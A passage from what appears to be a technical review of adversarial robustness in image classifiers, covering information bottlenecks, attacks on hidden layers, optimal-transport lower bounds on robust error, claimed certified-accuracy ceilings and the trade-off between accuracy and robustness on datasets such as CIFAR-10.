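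On CIFAR-10, even some ordinary networks with no bottleneck were more accurate than Mądry's adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8% under the same 20-step attack. A stronger set of attacks reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to zero. The bottleneck networks' accuracy varied with the random seed, and the best kept 15.8%. Its loss was almost flat around a test image, so the attacker could learn little from its gradients. This is gradient obfuscation, which makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

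Obfuscation is also easy to miss. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) rules it out with a list of checks, such as whether multi-step attacks succeed more often than one-step attacks. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on random noise that passes the usual checklist even though its apparent robustness comes from obfuscation. The paper recommends attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

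A more basic reason not to expect the bottleneck penalty to protect a network is that it limits only the average information about inputs drawn from the data, whereas smoothing limits how far the output distribution can move under every perturbation of a given length. The average is the same whether the neuron's mean switches from −2 to 2 over a long distance in image space or a tiny one.

Korshunova and colleagues built a small problem with two features, where it is obvious which one a network should use. The sign of the first, which ranges from −10 to 10, always gives the label. The sign of the second, which ranges from −1 to 1, matches the label 90% of the time. A network that passes on only the first sign needs 1 bit and would err on 10% of inputs under adversarial changes of up to 1. The trained bottleneck network also relied on the second feature, and an adversary could fool it by shifting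 that feature by 1.

### Bottlenecks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work that uses the name "information bottleneck" often leaves out the compression penalty. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small "student" network on adversarial examples while it imitates a larger, robust one. Instead of penalising the information a network retains, the method penalises differences between the two networks' hidden features. On CIFAR-10, the basic version reached 83.3% clean accuracy and 51.8% under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. Adding a second teacher trained on clean images raised clean accuracy to 84.0% and left robust accuracy at 51.9%. Both versions are more robust than the 2021 bottleneck networks, but adversarial training probably accounts for most of the gain.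 Larger students were also more robust, with 44.3% robust accuracy at 1 million parameters and 53.5% at 21 million.

Other results give little support to the penalty itself. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the standard compression term hardly differed between networks trained under very weak and very strong one-step attacks. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proposes a method for noisy labels that in theory inherits its robustness to attacks from the earlier bottlenecks. But stronger attacks removed most of the earlier bottlenecks' robustness, so inheriting it offers less protection than the claim suggests.

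Rounding is a more direct way to discard small changes. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) compresses radio signals about 146-fold by replacing their features with entries from a learned codebook. A small perturbation disappears unless it pushes a feature across the border between two entries. Codebooks with at least 128 entries were generally more accurate and more robust to attacks than smaller ones, so passing on somewhat more information helped here.

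A compression step can remove only adversarial perturbations that were added before it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares ordinary attacks on pixels with attacks on images already compressed by JPEG or a similar method. At the same budget, the attacks on compressed images did more damage.

### Attacks on hidden layers

When a network runs on two devices, an adversary can also attack after the compression. A phone may compute the first layers and send the result T to a server, which computes the rest. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, consider an adversary who intercepts T and adds a perturbation to it.

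Both networks have five blocks of layers. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. The table shows how often a multi-step gradient attack succeeded at two budgets, depending on where it entered the network.

| Point of attack | VGG16, 0.003 | VGG16, 0.015 | ResNet152, 0.003 | ResNet152, 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 98.8% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 99.4% |
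| After the first block | 50.3% | 98.5% | 65.5% | 99.1% |
| After the third block | 22.3% | 93.5% | 43.1% | 98.5% |
| After the last block | 6.5% | 35.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. If an attack on the input and an attack on the layer each cause the same loss of label information between the input and T, the attack on the input leaves T with less information because the altered input already contains less to pass on. This assumes that the adversary chose the perturbation without using the label, but gradient attacks normally use it.

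The experiments also use the same numerical perturbation budget across layers, even though hidden values, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range. The rescaling in Saxe and colleagues' objection doubles a layer's outputs without changing any prediction, which makes a fixed perturbation half as effective. A deep layer may therefore look robust partly because its values are large. An adversary at a hidden layer is also not weaker in principle. If its budget is big enough to cover every change that an attack on the input could cause at that layer, it can do everything an input adversary can, and more.

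When they inserted a compression layer with 12 channels into ResNet152, clean accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 77.5%, and attacks on the layer succeeded less often. With 3 channels, accuracy fell to 70.0% and the attacks generally succeeded more often again. Their theory attributes this to a balance between the layer's size and its ideal information about the label. But the size term comes from a theorem about the error in estimating mutual information from a finite sample, and that theorem doesn't limit what an adversary can do.

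They also estimated I(Y;T) in a small digit classifier with five methods. With ten labels, I(Y;T) can be at most 2.30 nats. Accuracy was 98.7% under the weakest attack on the input, so by Fano's inequality I(Y;T) must be at least 2.20 nats there if the digits are equally common. The estimates ranged from 1.28 to 27.4 nats. The low ones are lower bounds and the high ones are upper bounds, so they are consistent with each other but mostly uninformative.

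All five fell as the attack grew stronger, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that I(Y;T) measures robustness. But under the strongest attack on the input, accuracy was 1.2% while one of the lower bounds was still 1.51 nats, which allows an accuracy of up to 84%. If that estimate is sound, most of the label information was still in the layer, and the later layers were decoding it incorrectly.

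### Which information a layer discards

Discarding information can protect a network or make it fragile, depending on which information the network discards. The nine-copies example shows both effects. The input has 5.22 bits of entropy. A layer that passes on only the first copy and a layer that passes on only the majority value each keep 1 bit and discard 4.22. For any input, an adversary who may flip one copy can change the output of the layer that keeps the first copy, but the same adversary can change the majority layer's output for only 0.8% of inputs.

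The two views therefore concern different information. A layer helps when it removes differences between an input and its perturbed versions, and harms when it removes differences that a robust classifier would need to tell the classes apart. The views conflict only if someone claims that the amount of compression determines whether a layer helps. The experiments in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) fit this reading. A layer of human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, made a classifier more robust to attacks on the underlying image representation but less robust to attacks on the concepts themselves.

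*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied compression by narrowing a layer in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur fell from 77.2% at the widest layer to 50.2% at the narrowest, and accuracy on clean images fell along with it. Accuracy under attack was low at every width.

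## The case that the data set the limit

If a network's accuracy under attack is low whether its layers are wide or narrow, the cause may be the data. Two classes can be so close together that no classifier could tell them apart if an adversary can move every input by up to ε. On this view, the decisive limit is the optimal robust error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve under such an attack. It depends only on ε and how the classes are distributed, so it applies to every architecture and can be computed without training a network.

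### Pairing inputs that can meet

A fixed feature extractor can create conflicts between inputs of different classes, but some conflicts are already present in the data. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 0.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, an adversary with a budget of 0.4 can turn either into the image halfway between them, so no classifier can be robust on both. With a budget of ε, two inputs of different classes conflict in this way whenever they are at most 2ε apart.

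Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used such conflicts to derive an exact formula for the minimum robust error with two equally common classes. As with a fixed feature extractor, the minimum comes from pairing off as many conflicting images as possible. If each class has n images and there are M pairs, every classifier's robust error is at least M/(2n).

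Some classifier makes only M errors, though this is less obvious. The Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, a result about such pairings, implies that removing some set of M images eliminates every conflict. A classifier can then answer "cat" at every point that an adversary could reach from one of the remaining cats, and "dog" everywhere else. The adversary can't reach any of the "cat" points from a remaining dog, so the classifier is right about all the remaining images under every allowed perturbation.

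For continuous distributions, optimal transport replaces the pairing. This is the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here, moving an input of one class onto an input of the other costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

optimal robust error = ½(1 − C).

With a budget of zero, only identical inputs conflict, so C is the total variation distance between the classes and the formula gives the Bayes error. In the nine-copies example with two flips, inputs conflict if they differ in at most four copies. The best pairing covers 10.6% of each class, so C is 0.894 and the error is 5.3%, the same error as majority vote.

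The optimal plan also describes an attack in which the adversary moves both members of each pair to a common point. Any attack gives a lower bound on every classifier's error, and this attack gives the highest such bound.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof that starts from the classifier. A classifier that outputs 1 on a set A fails on every input of class 0 within ε of A and on every input of class 1 within ε of the region outside A. Strassen's theorem, a standard result in probability, links the best choice of A to the optimal transport plan. They also show that the optimal robust error is 50%, no better than guessing, exactly when moving each input by at most 2ε can turn one class's distribution into the other's.

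### Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are spherical Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and each centre is 2 from the midpoint between them. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift every input by ε towards the other class. The shifted centres are 2 − ε from the midpoint, so no classifier can have a robust error below Q(2 − ε), where Q is again the upper tail of the normal distribution. Picking the nearer original centre achieves exactly this error, because it fails only when noise moves an input more than 2 − ε towards the other class.

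| ℓ2 budget | Optimal robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% |

The number of dimensions makes no difference. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input lies at a distance of about 55 from the centre of its class, yet moving each input by a distance of 2 removes all its information about the label.

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for Gaussian classes with any shared covariance, and for budgets in any of the usual measures except ℓ0. When the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, an ℓ∞ adversary can pull each feature's class means towards zero by up to ε. If the means of feature i are +μᵢ and −μᵢ, the optimal robust error is Q(α), with

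α = √( Σ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ).

Suppose one strong feature has means of ±1.5 and 400 weak features have means of ±0.1. Without an adversary, the lowest possible error is 6.7% using the strong feature alone, 2.3% using the weak features together, and 0.6% using all of them. An adversary who can shift each feature by up to 0.1 can make the weak features useless and reduce the strong feature's means to ±1.4, which raises the lowest possible error to 8.1%.

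The weak features are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and Bhagoji and colleagues independently made the same observation. Non-robust features exist here because the adversary's distance measure differs from the one implied by the noise in the data, not because of anything a network does. The best rule also changes with the adversary's budget, and theorems about a trade-off between accuracy and robustness start from this fact.

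### When examples are scarce

These errors are for someone who knows the distribution. Bhagoji and colleagues also derive the lowest error that any learning algorithm can reach from n labelled examples. The class centres are μ and −μ, and each coordinate of μ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/m. The learner knows this setup but has to estimate μ from the examples.

The learner's best estimate is shorter than the true μ, because scarce data justify only a cautious guess. In d dimensions its squared length is about

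(d/m) · n/(m + n).

Replacing the true length with this one gives the optimal robust error. With d = 2,000 and m = 500, the true centres are still about 2 from the midpoint.

| Labelled examples | Best error without an adversary | Best error at an ℓ2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7% | 50% |
| 500 | 7.9% | 33.9% |
| 5,000 | 2.8% | 18.2% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With 100 examples, a learner can classify ordinary inputs fairly well, but no learner can do better than guessing against the adversary, because the estimated centre has a length of only 0.82, which is less than the adversary's budget. The data therefore limit robustness through both the distance between the classes and the number of examples, and more examples help only with the second limit.

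### Bounds for image datasets

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so Bhagoji and colleagues applied the pairing formula to the images themselves. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed all 4 million distances between images of different classes, and found the largest matching among the pairs within 2ε. They used classes 3 and 7 from each dataset, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits), dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They report similar results for other pairs of classes.

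They compared these floors with adversarially trained networks. The networks for the two greyscale sets classified 99.9% of clean images correctly, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified 97%.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget beyond which training failed | ℓ∞ budget up to which the floor is zero | Largest ℓ∞ budget with effective defences in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | just under 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8 | just under 0.5 | 0.3 |
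| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | about 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks' error was above the floor on all three datasets. The gap grew with the budget and was widest for CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog state that the CIFAR-10 floor is still zero at an ℓ2 budget of 3, twice the budget at which training failed. Conflicts between the sampled images therefore cannot explain the failure.

The ℓ∞ floors are even less restrictive. The two grayscale sets have almost no conflicts until the budget reaches 0.5, when the adversary can turn every image the same gray and the floor jumps to 50%. Pydi and Jog used 5,000 images per class and found that the CIFAR-10 floor was still zero at 40/255, five times the usual budget of 8/255.

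Bhagoji and colleagues infer from the large distances between CIFAR-10 images that the dataset's classes are better separated than those of the other two sets. But much of that distance comes from background and lighting, as it does in the dog photographs that Gao and colleagues compared.

### What a finite sample can show

A floor on robust error computed from a sample is exact for that sample. If it is 10% on a training set, no classifier can classify more than 90% of that set robustly. The floor is too low on average as an estimate for new images, because the best classifier for the sample only has to handle the images in it. A positive floor is therefore strong evidence of a limit, while a floor of zero shows only that some function could be robust on those images.

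The Gaussian classes show that a floor of zero can be misleading. In a sample of 2,000 inputs per class in 3,072 dimensions, with each class centre 2 from the midpoint, the closest two inputs of different classes will be about 73 apart. The floor computed from the sample therefore stays at zero until the budget reaches about 37, although the true optimal robust error is already 50% at a budget of 2. The sample contains no conflicts at that budget because its inputs are so far apart, and a realistic number of extra examples would not change this.

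Digits may have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues changed images of digits by at most 0.4 per pixel, and people read many of the edited images as a different digit. If images like these also occur as ordinary digits, a budget of only 0.2 is enough to turn an original and its edited version into the same image, and no classifier can be right about both. A sample of a few thousand images is unlikely to contain both images in such a pair.

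Pydi and Jog tried to fill the gaps by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. They paired the images as before, then applied the Gaussian formula within each pair to get a valid lower bound on error for the blurred data. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound rises from zero to 25%. But this figure uses noise with a standard deviation equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes. For a pair at that distance, the noise alone causes an error of Q(1), or 15.9%. Most of the 25% therefore comes from the blurring, so it is weak evidence about photographs that a person could recognise.

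Another line of work assumes a shape for the data instead of using samples, and relies on isoperimetry, the study of how small the surface of a region can be for its volume. In many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to the edge of any region that is not tiny. If inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and a classifier errs on 1% of them, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error. For comparison, a typical input in 3,072 dimensions has a length of 55. Pydi and Jog cite similar theorems for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or over all strings of bits, and some researchers conclude that adversarial examples are inevitable. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that these theorems depend on a classifier's clean error, so they give no limit for a classifier that makes no clean errors, and that they are informative only above a critical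 budget. It is also unclear whether photographs are spread out in the way the theorems require.

### More classes and other losses

With more than two classes, the limit on accuracy can depend on whether three or more images can be perturbed into the same input, not just on which pairs can. Suppose three images belong to three different classes, and any two of them can be perturbed into the same input. If all three cannot, a classifier that answers partly at random can be right half the time on each image. If all three can, its probabilities of being right at that shared input cannot add up to more than 1, so the best average accuracy is one third.

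Whether this difference matters depends on how one measures the budget. In ℓ2, if three images lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to move any two of them to the same point, but moving all three to one point takes about 0.58. In ℓ∞, the points within reach of an image form a box, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point, so a budget that is enough for every pair is also enough for all the images together.

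In the general problem, each input has a probability ψ of being classified correctly under the worst perturbation. Whenever inputs from different classes can all be perturbed to the same point, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The highest average ψ under these constraints is the optimal robust accuracy. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, credit this result to earlier papers and extend it to other losses, including the log loss that most networks minimise in training. For log loss, the constraints stay the same, but the goal is to minimise the average of −log ψ.

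This changes which classifier is best. Suppose one cat image conflicts with two dog images, which conflict with nothing else. The classifier with the fewest errors gets the cat wrong and both dogs right, for an error rate of one third. Under log loss, giving the cat's correct label zero probability would make the loss infinite. The best classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 for the cat and 2/3 for each dog, for an average loss of 0.64 nats. The minimum error rate is also a valid lower bound on the log loss, but it guarantees only 0.33 nats.

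García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses that lies between the two. For a parameter a between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − ψ^(1−a)) / (1 − a).

It equals the error probability at a = 0 and approaches the log loss as a approaches 1. Values of a in between give lower bounds on the log loss, which can be useful when the log loss is too hard to compute.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes. Considering only pairs or triples saves time and still gives a valid, though possibly lower, floor, because it only leaves out constraints. In a test on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with 50 images of each, adding triples made little difference at small budgets. At large ℓ∞ budgets, the solver did not finish the log-loss problem within its step limit. The same caution about finite samples applies even more strongly here, with only 50 images per class.

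### A ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10

Matching sampled images gives a minimum error of zero at ordinary perturbation budgets, but Zhang and Sun (2024) derive a far stricter limit with a different method. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* puts the highest possible certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 67.49%. It reports that certified training raised the accuracy achieved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and suggests that progress is slow because accuracy is already close to this limit.

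The 67.49% refers to an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Their argument starts from uncertainty about the labels. Some photographs are too blurred or ambiguous to have one certain label, and they note that people gave inconsistent labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling project. Requiring robustness adds more uncertainty, because each image must share its label with all its neighbours, including those that are also neighbours of images from another class.

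They compute the ceiling in four steps:

1. Estimate each class's distribution from its images by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at every image and averages the bumps.
2. Blur the distributions by spreading each input evenly over all the perturbations within the budget.
3. Give every point the label that is most probable after the blurring, and mark all points within the budget of a boundary between labels.
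4. Count all the blurred probability in the marked region as error, and add the ordinary Bayes error elsewhere.

The second step alone gives a valid lower bound. The adversary may choose random noise within the budget as its attack, so no classifier's robust error can be lower than the Bayes error after the blurring. On two artificial problems with two-dimensional inputs, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other.

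The last two steps are not sound in general. For Gaussian classes in one dimension with centres 2 from the midpoint and a budget of 1, the four steps give an irreducible error of 19.5%, but a threshold at the midpoint has a robust error of 15.9%. The method counts the perturbation twice, because it first moves each input at random by up to the budget and then treats it as an error if it lands within the budget of the boundary.

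The distributions are also hard to estimate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which are very few for 3,072 dimensions, so the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps hardly overlap and put the ceiling close to 100%, while wide bumps make the classes overlap and lower it. The transport floors for pairs of classes, computed from the images without any bumps, were still zero at twenty times this budget.

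Zhang and Sun separately estimate the ordinary Bayes error at 3.1% to 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the best network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison misclassifies only 0.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. This may be because the estimate reflects disagreement about what an image shows, while each test image has one fixed label that a network can learn to match.

They also consider a stricter definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to give every possible neighbour of an input its own correct label. An input counts as lost if any neighbour's label is uncertain. With overlapping Gaussian classes, every input has some chance of belonging to either class, so no classifier could be robust anywhere. Under this definition, a network's certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to practically zero on one of their artificial problems, and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10.

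Relaxing the definition of robustness raises the ceiling on accuracy. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, allow a small share of an input's neighbours, such as 10%, to be classified differently from the input. The best rule then gives each input the most common label in its neighbourhood, much like the vote in randomized smoothing, and the ceiling rises with the share allowed.

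In high dimensions, this relaxation removes nearly all the difficulty. With the Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions and an ℓ2 budget of 1, allowing 10% reduces the best error from 15.9% to 2.4%, which is almost the same as the best error with no adversary. But the relaxed guarantee offers little protection against a deliberate attack, because an adversary's change always points towards the other class and a random change hardly ever does.

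### How close networks come

Certified results at comparable budgets do not by themselves refute the ceiling of 67.49%. The certified accuracy of 62.84% from 2023 is below it. A certificate for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.43 would also cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255, but the highest certified accuracy in the *LipNeXt* comparison at a slightly smaller ℓ2 budget is 49.0%, achieved by the AOL network.

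Tested accuracies are far above the ceiling. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so its tested accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high. Zhang and Sun derive their ceiling for all classifiers, whether or not their robustness can be certified. If the ceiling were correct, at least 7.8% of the test images would have to be vulnerable to changes of 2/255 that AutoAttack missed while searching a range four times as wide. Given the problems with the method, it is more likely that the ceiling is too low.

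The best network therefore shows that the optimal robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most about 24.7%, provided that AutoAttack finds nearly all the successful perturbations. The matched images give a lower bound of zero, which may be far too low. These bounds are consistent with the data allowing almost perfect robustness, but also with a large part of the remaining error being unavoidable.

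Testing people could help narrow the range. A person is also a classifier, so the optimal robust error cannot be higher than a person's. But most attacked images are designed to fool a particular network, so a person's score on them measures how well that attack transfers to people. An attack designed for people might cause more errors, so high human accuracy on these images is weaker evidence of a low optimal error than it appears.

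Human answers can also show when a perturbation budget is too large. On the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand, most people's answers would usually count as wrong if scored against the original labels. A certified network could then look far more robust than people only because it kept giving the original label.

The transport formula also scores answers against the original label, however the image has changed. Pydi and Jog describe an alternative that judges each answer by the true label of the perturbed image. If every image has exactly one true label, a classifier that always gives that label makes no errors at any perturbation budget, so the limit from conflicting pairs disappears. With blurred or ambiguous images, the ordinary Bayes error remains under either definition.

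## Whether accuracy and robustness must be traded

Accuracy and robustness must be traded only if no single classifier is best both with and without an adversary. A limit on robust accuracy does not by itself imply such a trade-off. The nine-copies example has no trade-off, because the majority vote has the lowest possible error whether the adversary flips zero, one, two or three copies. The same is true of round Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 budget, where one classifier is also best with and without an adversary. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best rule for Gaussian classes can change with ε, and Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this alone creates a trade-off.

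The word "robustness" can also be confusing. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its answer under attack, but with two equally common classes it is right only half the time. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) therefore treats accuracy, robustness and robust accuracy as three separate quantities. Most of the dispute is about clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

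### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a constructed problem in which every classifier faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals Y with probability p, for example 95%, and −Y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian, each with mean ηY and variance 1, where η is small.

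Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.87% of the time. The best rule, which combines all the features, is right 99.95% of the time.

An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label, moving its mean from 0.03Y to −0.03Y. The average of these features is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that reads only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

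Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most e, then at any ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η

robust accuracy ≤ e · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.95% | 1% |

The proof compares attacked inputs of one class with clean inputs of the other. If an attacked input with Y = +1 has a correct first feature, that feature is +1, while its weak features are distributed like those of class −1. A clean input of class −1 whose first feature is wrong has exactly the same distribution. A classifier therefore predicts +1 equally often for both, so it is right about the attacked input exactly as often as it is wrong about the clean one.

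These clean inputs make up 5% of the clean data, while their attacked counterparts make up 95% of the attacked data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of the clean data, which is a fifth of that 5%. It is therefore right about at most a fifth of the attacked counterparts, or 19% of the attacked data. Errors on the other clean inputs raise robust accuracy far less, because those inputs are 19 times more common than their attacked counterparts.

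Some classifiers come close to the limit. For example, a classifier that uses the first feature for a random fifth of its answers and the average of the weak features for the rest has 98.9% clean accuracy and 19.1% robust accuracy.

The attack in the proof removes no information about Y, since anyone who knew about it could undo it, as with the fixed rule in the nine-copies example. A smaller attack, with a budget of η, can remove information by giving every weak feature a mean of zero in both classes. This leaves only the 0.71 bits in the first feature. The optimal robust error is therefore 5% at every budget from 0.03 up to 1.

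### Trade-offs in trained networks

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each adversarially trained network at the budget it was trained with. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
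| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. It improved clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on handwritten digits. Even with the full set of digits, adversarial training with small perturbation budgets left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Bunzel compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy averages 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the average gap is 8.5 points. Only two of the 184 matched networks are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

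However, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison is more accurate on clean images than even the ordinary network that Tsipras and colleagues trained in 2018. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, compared with 41.9% in their work. The 2018 networks were therefore far from any limit set by the data, and some of today's gap may also come from the training methods.

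### Distances between classes in image datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that image classification involves no inherent trade-off between the two. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image with a different label. An adversary can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
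|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes, grouped) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two datasets, Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

They then prove that separation makes perfect robust accuracy possible for any number of classes. Their classifier extends the earlier rule for cats and dogs by picking the class that contains the possible image nearest to the input. If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than r.

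The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict this, because its Gaussian features can take any value, so the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues consider separated classes a more realistic assumption for images, and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic.

But a sample from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would also look well separated, as samples from round Gaussian classes do. With 10,000 weak features and 5,000 inputs per class, the two closest inputs from different classes would be about 4.4 apart, over 70 times the budget of 0.06.

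Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not distributions, but argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. Close pairs are just as rare in the constructed problem, and the trade-off there is still severe. Their measurements, like the transport floors, do rule out conflicts between the sampled images as the cause of the lost accuracy.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

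The nearest-image classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class, but a network has to learn from examples. Yang and colleagues found that robustness carries over poorly to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images.

Some of this loss was avoidable. TRADES is a training method that balances clean accuracy against smoothness around each training image. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised its clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

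Even when the classes are separated, limited network size can cause a trade-off. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network can robustly fit N separated training examples in d dimensions with roughly N × d parameters. For some separated distributions, however, the number of parameters needed for low robust error on new inputs grows exponentially with d. This holds even if a flat boundary separates the classes, which makes high clean accuracy easy, and even if the allowed perturbation is tiny.

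Their result is for the worst case, and photographs may be easier. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k instead. Salvatore and colleagues measured a dimension of about 10 for natural images of one class, which would make the required size far smaller than if it depended on all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

The related law of robustness concerns networks that fit their training data with a smooth function. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, for certain distributions, fitting n examples this way takes at least on the order of n × d parameters, where d is the input dimension. That is about 154 million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A version for arbitrary distributions only requires the function's steepness to grow like n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so hardly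 a restriction.

With no limit on the classifier's complexity, the trade-off fades as the perturbation budget ε shrinks. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the most robust decision boundary for two classes with the boundary of the Bayes classifier. They assume that the class densities are continuous and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The two boundaries then lie within a constant times ε of each other if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

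The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one for linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed while the perturbation budget shrinks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues construct a problem in which the budget is twice the signal in each weak feature.

Their guarantee has little practical use for photographs. The constant typically grows with the dimension d, and the version for finite data needs more than ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that number has over 6,900 digits.

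Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predicted from the scaling of adversarial training that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimated from a small study that people's accuracy would have a similar limit, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Such a limit on robust accuracy would not require any loss of clean accuracy.

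### A bound for robot-action models

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims an information-theoretic trade-off for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. These models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In earlier work that Tai cites, a multi-step attack at 16/255 cut the success rate of one of them, OpenVLA-7B, from 95% to under 5% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

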